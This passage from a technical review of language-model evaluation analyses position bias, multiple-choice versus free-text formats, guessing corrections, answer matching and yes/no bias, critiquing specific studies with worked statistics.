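They also claim that reasoning models, which they call thinking models, are nearly immune to position bias. They tested this on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same company. DeepSeek-V4 had almost no bias to remove, since its spread was already 1.5 points with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so the evidence for the claim is mainly an improvement in DeepSeek-V3.2.

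Results from the American law school admission test give the claim some support. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, eight thinking models answered 1,037 questions in the original order and again after one random shuffle. No model's accuracy changed significantly, but this is weak evidence, because a shuffle leaves right answers spread over all the letters, so a model that favoured A would score about the same both times. More informatively, the letters the models chose did not differ significantly from an even spread, even for two small models that were right only about 60% of the time and so made many errors in which a bias could have shown.

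In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the strongest position biases, although it usually identified the flaw when it chose correctly. Several models also produced longer thinking traces and reported less confidence when the original came second.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices. Having the models explain their reasoning before choosing increased the estimated position bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth. These were ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and an economic choice may have no right answer that reasoning could reach. Thinking probably reduces position bias on exam questions, but "nearly immune" is too strong a description of models in general.

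### A small spread with many changed answers

Li and colleagues report accuracy for each position, not how often the answer to a particular question changed. Two hypothetical models could each answer 100 questions four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Both are always right on 60 questions and right in only one position on the other 40. For the first model, that position is A, B, C and D for ten questions each. For the second, it is always A. Moving the right answer affects whether each model is correct on 40 questions, but the first model's accuracy is 70% at every position, while the second's is 100% at A and 60% elsewhere.

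| | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Spread | Questions whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 40 |
| Second model | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40 points | 40 |

Option order affects both models equally often, but the first model's gains and losses cancel. Ok and colleagues show that the spread in accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions whose answer changes. GPT-5.2's spread is 3.6 points, so at least 3.6% of its answers changed, and the true share could be much higher. Changes from one wrong option to another don't affect the spread.

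Accuracy limits how many questions can have answers that change, because each of those questions must receive at least one wrong answer. If a model answers 100 questions in four rotations and is right 90% of the time, 40 of its 400 answers are wrong, so the answer can change on at most 40 questions.

On the law school test, QwQ-32B scored 93.2% both before and after the shuffle. It got 32 questions right only in the original order and another 32 only in the new one. A distilled DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but its answers to 308 questions, or 30%, switched between right and wrong.

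Changes like these don't have to come from the order, since small models often change their answers when the identical question is repeated. Ok and colleagues checked for this kind of random variation in three recent OpenAI models. They asked 535 MMLU questions in four rotations and then repeated the first one. The figures are percentages of questions:

| Model | Answer changed at least once in four rotations | Two runs in the same order disagreed | Two runs in different orders disagreed |
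|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

None of the three models showed a detectable preference for a position. Luna still changed its answer on about a third of the questions when the options were reordered. It was the only model whose answers changed clearly more often with a new order than with a repeated run, but the difference was only about four percentage points, so most of its changes were probably random.

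## Multiple choice versus free text

Removing the options from a question gets rid of position and label bias, but it also changes the task. A model asked for Australia's capital now has to recall the name instead of recognising it in a list of Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. It can no longer reach the answer by ruling out the other options, and a blind guess will almost never be right.

Grading also changes, because a program can check a letter against an answer key, but grading free text requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Some questions, such as "Which of these cities is a national capital?", make no sense without their list of options.

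### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of N options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is

p = k + (1 − k)/N, so k = (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

With four options and a score of 70%, the share of questions the model knows, k, is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 60, guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of those right by luck. Subtracting a third of a point for every wrong answer gives the same result: 70 − 30/3 = 60.

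One scoring scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes this penalty in the prompt, which states that a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1) points, where N is the number of options, and that abstaining scores zero. A blind guess among four options then gains 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining only if the model can do better than chance.

Correcting for guessing removes the benefit of blind guessing but not of seeing the options, which help a model that has partial knowledge, as models often do. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and can rule out Melbourne and Perth but not Sydney. If it guesses between Sydney and Canberra, it will be right half the time and still get a third of the credit after the correction, though in free text it might answer "Sydney" every time.

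### The same questions in both formats

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave three models 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, both as multiple choice and as free text, and people graded the free-text answers. All three models did better on multiple choice. The correlation between being right in one format and being right in the other was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B.

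The researchers call these correlations remarkably low, but that description does not fit 0.70. A difference in difficulty between the formats also lowers the correlation by itself. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with options and 50% without, and it gets every question right with options that it gets right in free text. The correlation is then only 0.5.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a larger, more recent comparison in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots questions about one day's BBC News reports, first with five answer options and then without, and collected 850 pairs of replies. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the replies. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini, but the chatbots ranked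 in the same order in both formats.

Blind guessing explains only about 3 points of this 16-point gap, since correcting 86.9% for guessing among five options gives 83.6%. The options probably helped in other ways, although Suzgun and colleagues designed the wrong ones to keep the chatbots from ruling them out. In a separate test without web search, the chatbots still got 51–61% of multiple-choice questions right, far above the 20% expected from chance, even though the events happened after the models' training. The main comparison left web search on, so it measures how well the chatbots find and report facts more than how well they recall them.

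Guessing can matter more on harder questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The average accuracy of 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Correcting for guessing lowers the average multiple-choice score to about 55%, close to the free-text score. It lowers the best model's multiple-choice score only to 88%, so most of that model's drop has some other cause.

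On calculation questions, a model can also work backwards from the options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models scored 12 to 39 points higher when they chose an answer than when they had to compute it.

Free text is not always harder than multiple choice. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six difficult patient cases in both formats, with the same images and clinical question. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 differed between formats. In ten of these, the system failed with options and passed without them, and in the other six it passed with options and failed without them.

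Sharma and colleagues argue that the effect of format is real because the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. But such an interval would exclude zero even if only one verdict had changed. Each system answered each version only once, so some verdicts could have changed by chance. Six of the ten changes in favour of free text came from one case, about a patient's neck. Without that case, four changes favour free text and six favour multiple choice.

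The two formats also had different grading standards. A multiple-choice answer passed only if the system chose the right option and its reasoning was sound, while a free-text answer passed if acting on it would be acceptable care. A system could therefore recommend the same treatment in both formats and pass in only one. Because the study had only six cases, it is better evidence that a change of format can help or hurt a system's results than of how often it does.

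Models sometimes do better in free text because of a flaw in the multiple-choice version. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small Gemma model judged how urgently patients needed care and was right 71.7% of the time in free text, but 55.0% of the time with lettered options. In the 14 cases that account for the gap, it chose B when the right answer was C. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of urgency raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%.

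Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, compared four formats. They wrote three wordings of each question in each format and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two right. Before any extra training, GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had these results:

| Format | Questions solved |
|---|---|
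| True/false | 62.6% |
| Multiple choice | 47.7% |
| Open question | 26.6% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% |
| At least one of the four | 76.7% |
| All four | 12.1% |

The two formats that require the model to supply the answer gave similar results, both far below multiple choice. The 76.7% is too high as a measure of what the model knows, because random guessing on true/false alone would solve half the questions. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, so the gaps between formats shrink with size but remain large.

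### A lower score or a different answer

A fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has changed its claim. Here are some possible pairs of replies about Australia's capital:

| Choice from the list | Free-text reply | Does correctness change? | Do the claims conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Canberra | I'm not sure. | yes | no |
| Melbourne | Sydney | no | yes |
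| Melbourne | Hobart | no | not necessarily |

The model that answers "I'm not sure" may be able to pick Canberra from a list but not produce it unprompted. A model that would answer Hobart in free text can't choose it here because it isn't on the list, so Melbourne may only be its second choice.

The paired studies mostly compare grades, which cannot distinguish these cases, and gains and losses can cancel out in their averages. In the news study, about 13% of the multiple-choice replies and 29% of the free-text replies were wrong. The grade could therefore have changed in anywhere from about 16% of pairs, if every question the chatbots missed in multiple choice was also missed in free text, to about 42%, if they never missed the same question in both formats.

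To measure conflicts directly, a researcher would have to classify each free-text reply as one of the listed options, an answer outside the list, or an abstention. Only a reply that matches a different option from the one the model chose in the multiple-choice format is clear evidence that the model has changed its claim.

### Choosing an answer without the question

A model may also choose the right option for reasons that have little to do with the fact in question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), four language models could often pick the right answer when they saw only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. It learned from some of a benchmark's questions, with the question text removed, and took the test on others:

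| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Other researchers had made GoldenSwag from HellaSwag to reduce these problems, but the trained model did even better on it than on HellaSwag (87%). MMLU-Pro has more wrong options than MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo generated many of them, and these may be easier to tell apart from the right answers.

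These figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it ordinary models use. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Stronger models can do well without special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, and all scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC's school science questions.

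In one ARC question, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat) are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, the car engine, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

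Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models and found that the models often recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the right answer and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The traces may not fully reveal how the models chose, and some models may have seen the questions in training, but the results suggest that some successes took more skill than a simple trick.

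A model that can guess answers from the options alone may not rely on this ability when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to test for such reliance and found none in 12 models. Their result may not hold for newer models or for factual tests, but it means that accuracy from options alone does not measure how much a normal score is inflated.

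*BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for checking benchmarks, takes account of this distinction. It shows three strong models only the answer options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. If they choose the right answer but guess a different question, the tool flags the item, since this suggests a cue in the options. A model that uses such a cue and then fails in free text may never have known the answer.

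### Grading free text with answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model under test is given only the question and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, then compares the reply with a reference answer, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. This is easier than judging the reply without a reference, because the matcher doesn't need to be able to answer the question.

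They compared several methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the free-text answers of the tested model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on which problems the model solved. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the most probable text, with no list in the prompt | 0.07 |
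| Choose from a list of options | 0.26 |
| Judge each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Free text, graded by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free text, matched to a reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free text, matched to a reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often gave different results for which problems the model could solve. The low values for the option-based methods mean that choosing the correct option doesn't reliably predict whether the model can write the answer, not that those methods record the model's choices incorrectly.

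For questions with answers in words, people graded replies from four leading models on parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent language models used to match replies to reference answers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to free text lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. It also changed some rankings among 17 models, unlike in the news study.

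Answer matching doesn't work for every question. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without their options and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics, so the results may not apply to typical multiple-choice questions.

The main objection to the proposal is that it relies on a model to grade answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague reply or several answers at once, such as "Canberra or Sydney". They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a score that is unusually high only under matching would look suspicious.

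Agreement between graders is encouraging, but models can share a mistake, so a check against human grades is still necessary. The three graders in the news study all agreed on 94.7% of replies, and the choice of grader changed overall accuracy by less than a point. On the free-text version of GPQA-Diamond, Chen used five graders, whose agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 on a scale similar to Scott's π.

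### The first letter and the written answer

Keeping the options makes grading easier, but an evaluator still has to find out which one the model chose. A common method was to take whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the first token of the reply. This suits a base model, but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the most probable letter may differ from the one it later gives in its reply.

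Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on MMLU. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. These are the results for four of the six models, all now outdated:

| Model | First letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, first letter | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
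| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2%, partly because models refused to give an opinion. A sample reply in the prompt could also skew the first-letter method. When the sample read "Answer: C", the method selected C about 85% of the time for Llama-2 70B, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

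When the options were reordered, written answers were also more stable than first letters for models in which the two often differed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured this with the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. For Gemma 7B, entropy was 0.87 with first letters and 0.56 with written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose first letter usually matched its written answer, it was 0.52 with both. Some of the sensitivity to order in older studies may therefore come from reading a first letter that differs from the answer the model would have written.

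Many later evaluations read the written reply, but extracting a letter from it can introduce new errors. The extractor in *SLMJury* (2026) searches for explicit statements such as "the answer is (B)" and works from the end of the reply, so the final choice overrides options the model considered earlier. Liu and colleagues also start with fixed rules, and pass the reply to a language model if the rules find no clear answer or conflicting ones.

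*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a scoring error that starts with an extractor that looks for an answer in a special box and returns the entire reply if there isn't one. The scoring program then reads the first character, so a reply that begins with the word "Answer" counts as option A. Long replies returned whole earned credit this way in 7.0% of outputs from base models and 4.6% of outputs from models with further training.

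Chen found a similar fault in an early version of his own grading program and regraded the saved replies. The fault had changed the average model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, and that of Llama-4 Maverick, which tends to write long replies, by 26. An error of that size is larger than many of the differences between formats, so a researcher who finds such a difference should first check how the grading program read the answers.

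### Short answers and long ones

Free-text answers can also disagree with each other. A model may correctly answer "When was Einstein born?" and then give a different date in an account of Einstein's life. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each of 600 Wikipedia topics, every model answered five short questions separately and one long question that asked for all five facts in a single reply.

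For nearly every model, the short and long answers received the same grade on 73–78% of facts. Every model got both answers wrong more often than it got both right, so much of this agreement reflects facts the models probably didn't know. Two different wrong answers also counted as agreement.

When the grades differed, usually only the short answer was correct, meaning the model could produce the fact but failed to do so in a longer reply. Some of the disagreement may come from grading, though. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with a human on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If the grader was wrong every time it disagreed with the human, and its errors were independent, grading errors alone would make about 12% of facts look inconsistent. The observed share was 22–27%. Random grading errors would also not easily explain why the short answers did better.

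Accuracy in the long replies fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. But another model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may have put the most prominent facts first. Asking for the same five facts in separate short questions, or shuffling their order in the long question, would help distinguish these explanations.

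They also found that correct and incorrect answers came in runs. After four correct facts, a model got the next one right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, its accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. They interpret this as momentum, with each answer affecting the next. A simpler explanation is that the topics differed in difficulty, since half came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A model that has just given four correct facts is probably writing about a familiar topic, so it would be more likely to get the fifth right even if the earlier answers didn't affect it.

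## True/false and yes/no questions

Yes/no questions are easy to grade because a program only has to read one word. But the model has to judge a claim that someone else supplies, and its answer may depend on how the question presents that claim. A model contradicts itself if it answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital and "yes" when asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" One possible reason is a tendency to agree with whatever claim a question contains, which survey researchers call acquiescence or yes-bias. A model can also have a no-bias, a preference for answering "no" regardless of what "no" means in the question.

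### Four reasons to answer "yes"

Suppose a user writes, "I think Canberra is the capital of Australia. Is that right? Answer yes or no." A model could answer "yes" for at least four reasons. The table shows a change to the prompt that tests for each one, and the reply to expect if that were the model's only reason:

| Reason for "yes" | Change to the prompt | New reply |
|---|---|---|
| It judges the claim true | Replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" | no |
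| It agrees with the asker | Write "I doubt that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Is it?" | no |
| It prefers the word "yes" | Ask "Is that wrong?" | yes |
| It prefers the first option listed | Write "Answer no or yes" | no |

The last reason is position bias between the two options. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and their effects can cancel out. A "yes" to "Is that wrong?" is still ambiguous, because the model may favor the word "yes" or may affirm whatever the question proposes. A researcher can separate these two tendencies by having the model reply with letters that stand for the two answers.

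### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 70% of true statements about capitals and to 20% of false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgments, converts these two rates into measures of sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well the model tells true statements from false ones, and bias is how readily it says "yes" to either kind.

The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some amount of evidence that it is true. The amounts follow a bell curve for true statements and another of the same width for false ones, with a lower average. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, then

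d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37

c = −½ × [z(0.70) + z(0.20)] = −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) = 0.16.

Here d′ is the distance between the two averages, and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the model leans towards "no", as this one does slightly. In the next table, d′ stays at 1.37 and only the threshold changes. Accuracy is calculated for equal numbers of true and false statements.

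| c | "Yes" to true statements | "Yes" to false statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 62% | 66% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.16 | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| 1 | 38% | 5% | 66% |

The first and last models have equal knowledge, yet one accepts most false statements and the other rejects most true ones. A test can show this only if it includes both true and false statements. Thomas and Thomas used a set of true theorems, so their test could not show it. The calculation also does not explain the bias. A bias towards "no" could come from the word itself, its position in the prompt or a cautious threshold.

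### More "no" answers about legal texts

People in surveys agree about 10% too often, according to an estimate cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). To test whether models do the same, Braun had five of them classify 7,595 legal texts, for example by deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Braun worded the question five ways for each text, which produced about 38,000 variants. The neutral version asked what type of sentence it was and offered "Definition" or "Other". The other four asked for "yes" or "no" and began "Is the sentence…", "Do you agree…", "Don't you agree…" and "Do you disagree…".

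The table shows how often each model put the 3,394 English texts in the first category, such as "definition". In the last column, answering "no" puts a text in that category.

| Model | Neutral | "Is the sentence…" | "Do you agree…" | "Do you disagree…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
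| Llama-3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Correct answers | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Braun compares the number of "no" replies with the number of texts that the same model put in the second category under the neutral question. With the plain yes/no question, there were 31% to 203% more "no" replies. With "Do you disagree", there were more for four models and 83% fewer for Llama-3.3 70B. Braun concludes that in English the models prefer the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

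However, the neutral question is a poor baseline. It always listed the same category first, and the models chose that category for 52% to 88% of the texts, although it was right for only 49%. In one task about clauses that stop a party from soliciting customers, all five models chose the first category for all 84 texts, so they were right on half. They were right on 94–98% with the plain yes/no question.

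A model that stopped making these mistakes would say "no" more often even if it had no preference for the word. About three quarters of GPT-4o's additional "no" replies to the plain question were correct, and its accuracy on the English texts rose from 68% to 81%. The order of the categories may not fully explain the earlier mistakes, since "Yes" also came first in the yes/no prompts. Some neutral questions were worded as if the first category applied. One asked what a clause specified about liability and allowed only "Cap" or "Uncapped", although a clause may specify neither.

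Another problem with the "Do you disagree" result is that a "no" puts the text in the first category, but Braun compares it with neutral replies that put the text in the second. In all five models, "no" was less common than neutral replies that put the text in the first category.

Braun's counts can also show whether models favour "yes" or "no" without using the neutral question. A model should answer "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", whatever its view of a text, so "no" should make up half of all replies to the pair. In English, "no" made up 35–40% of replies for four of the models and 51% for GPT-4o, so by this test the four lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Braun's data are weaker evidence that models prefer the word "no" than that they apply a category less readily when the question names only that category.

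### "No" as a substitute for "I don't know"

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, used a better baseline, a choice between two full statements. For example, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" becomes a choice between "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". A model can then reject the claim by choosing the second statement instead of answering "no".

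For each format, they subtract accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" from accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no". Call this difference Δ. The negative bias score is

NBS = ½ × (Δ with yes/no replies − Δ with two statements).

If a model answers "yes" or "no" correctly for 70% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the first Δ is 0.10. If it chooses between statements correctly for 78% of true claims and 74% of false ones, the second Δ is −0.04, and the score is 0.07. Subtracting one Δ from the other is useful because a model that has no information about a subject has some reason to reject any specific claim about it. This tendency should affect both formats and mostly cancel out.

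Song and colleagues also wanted to know whether the bias depends on what a model knows. They first put each question to the model without asking for "yes" or "no". Some questions had short answers, which the model gave in its own words or declined to give. For the others, it chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in three different orders, and Song and colleagues kept only the questions with the same choice each time. They then sorted the questions by whether the model had given the right answer, a wrong one or none. These are the scores for four models, averaged over seven datasets:

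| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

In every model, the score was highest where the model had no answer, although Mistral's was still slightly below zero. Song and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, in which a model answers "no" when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5 rejected at least 83% of the true claims for which it had no answer.

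Part of the pattern follows from the measure, because the two accuracies can't differ much when both are near 100%. Suppose c is 0.5 in two groups of questions, so the threshold is equally biased in both. If d′ is 4 in the first group, the model is right on 93% of true claims and 99% of false ones, a gap of 6 points. If d′ is 0.5 in the second, the figures are 40% and 77%, a gap of 37 points. The same bias changes far more answers where the model is worse at telling true claims from false ones.

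Song and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. For the questions to which the models had given no answer, the scores were:

| Model | Nothing added | Relevant text | "I don't know" option | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

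Giving the three biased models a text that contained the answer reduced their bias. Letting them decline to answer also reduced it, and they dropped more "no" answers than "yes" answers. In this group, GPT-4o dropped more than half of its "no" answers, including 62% of those that wrongly rejected a true claim, but only 34% of its correct "yes" answers. It therefore seems to have given many of its "no" answers because it didn't know.

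The option also led Qwen2.5 to withdraw 60% of the correct "no" answers and 9% of the correct "yes" answers it had given in the first stage. An evaluator who offers the option to reduce false denials may also lose many correct ones.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the score for three of the four models. One example suggests that this is because models reject claims they can't confirm. When asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes". When told to reason first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, noted that no widely available information confirmed his attendance, and changed its answer to "no".

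Song and colleagues also presented the answers as lettered options, (A) Yes and (B) No. This mostly reduced the lean towards "no" in every model except Mistral. They conclude that writing the word "no" is part of the cause. In their example, though, "Yes" is option A, so a preference for the letter A or for the first option would have a similar effect.

### Separating the word, the place and the verdict

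When "no" is printed after "yes", a model might choose it because it favors the word "no", the last option, or rejecting the claim. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these three factors separately in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. The questions concerned moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save others. One version asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and another asked whether the model opposed it. Each version appeared with "yes" first and with "no" first.

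Huang's main measure is the share of replies that favour a course of action when "yes" means supporting it, minus the share that favour it when "no" means supporting it. A model whose answers depend only on the dilemma scores 0. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off and "yes" printed first, scored −0.91. Printing "no" first reverses any effect of place but leaves the effect of the word unchanged. Comparing the two orders splits the score into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the last place:

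- "Yes" first: −0.70 − 0.21 = −0.91
- "No" first: −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49

Huang describes the estimate as less certain than most because fewer complete sets of replies were usable than planned, but it is large enough to leave little doubt about its direction.

This design still cannot separate a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and independently varied the question's direction, the meaning of each letter and the order of the answers. A model that still favours the affirmative answer across all these combinations is biased toward the verdict itself.

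With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased, scoring −0.08 in the yes/no test and −0.03 for the word. When it answered with letters, however, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest of any model. The pull also appeared when Huang used other pairs of labels. It may have been present in the yes/no test too, but cancelled by an opposite pull towards the word "no". Alternatively, it may arise only when a model answers with arbitrary labels. Sonnet 4.5 had no clear pull towards either verdict, so its large bias came from the word and the place.

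Every model showed at least one of these biases in at least one setting, but the mix varied widely. The evidence is weaker than the number of trials makes it look, because the main results come from only 18 dilemmas. Repeating each one many thousands of times measures a model's response to that dilemma precisely, but doesn't show how the model would respond to others.

Moral dilemmas also differ from factual questions. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, and a model may neither approve of an action nor oppose it, whereas Canberra either is or isn't the capital of Australia. Sonnet 4.5's score therefore says little about how often it would deny a true fact. The finding most likely to carry over is that the biases were largest where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with

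P(choose the course) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, estimated from separate numerical ratings. The format pushes the stance up or down by m, and s is the width of the range in which the model wavers.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At θ = 0, the model chooses the course 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. At θ = 0.9, the figures are 99.6% and 97.1%. If θ instead stood for how strongly a model favoured a factual claim over its negation, a claim about a well-known capital would be near one end of the scale and a claim about an obscure one near the middle. That would fit the results of Song and colleagues, and the finding by Ok and colleagues that option order changes answers mostly when the two leading options are close. A test of famous capitals would then show almost no bias in any good model, however biased the model was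 on harder questions.

The largest biases shrank when the models reasoned at length. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero and Opus 5's 0.28 closer. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of place but not the effect of the word. Song and colleagues found the opposite, but they prompted older models to reason, mostly about facts for which the models had little evidence. Huang also found that asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of replies.

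Models could also state their decision in their own words, which a second model then classified. About 97.5% of these replies clearly chose a course of action. When judging models from two families both found a clear choice, they never recorded opposite ones. The choices agreed well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). For factual questions, the equivalent would be a free-text question graded by answer matching.

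### Leading questions

A question can also suggest which answer the asker wants. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes/no questions in four ways: with synonyms, antonyms, an expression that seeks agreement, and a stronger expression of the same kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. The models were especially inconsistent after antonym swaps, which reverse the right answer, as when "Is it possible?" becomes "Is it impossible?" Pretrained models already showed some of these tendencies, and later training did not fully remove them.

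Similarly, in Braun's data, changing "Do you agree" to "Don't you agree" raised the share of "yes" replies to the English questions by 4 to 8 percentage points in all five models.

Negative questions such as "Is it not correct that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" are hard to score because English speakers use them in two ways. They can ask whether the claim is incorrect, but more often they invite the listener to confirm it. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) compared such questions with unambiguous ones that used "incorrect" or "invalid". Both kinds asked about inferences, such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might be there. The 29 models were right on 52.3% of questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% of those with "not correct" or "not valid".

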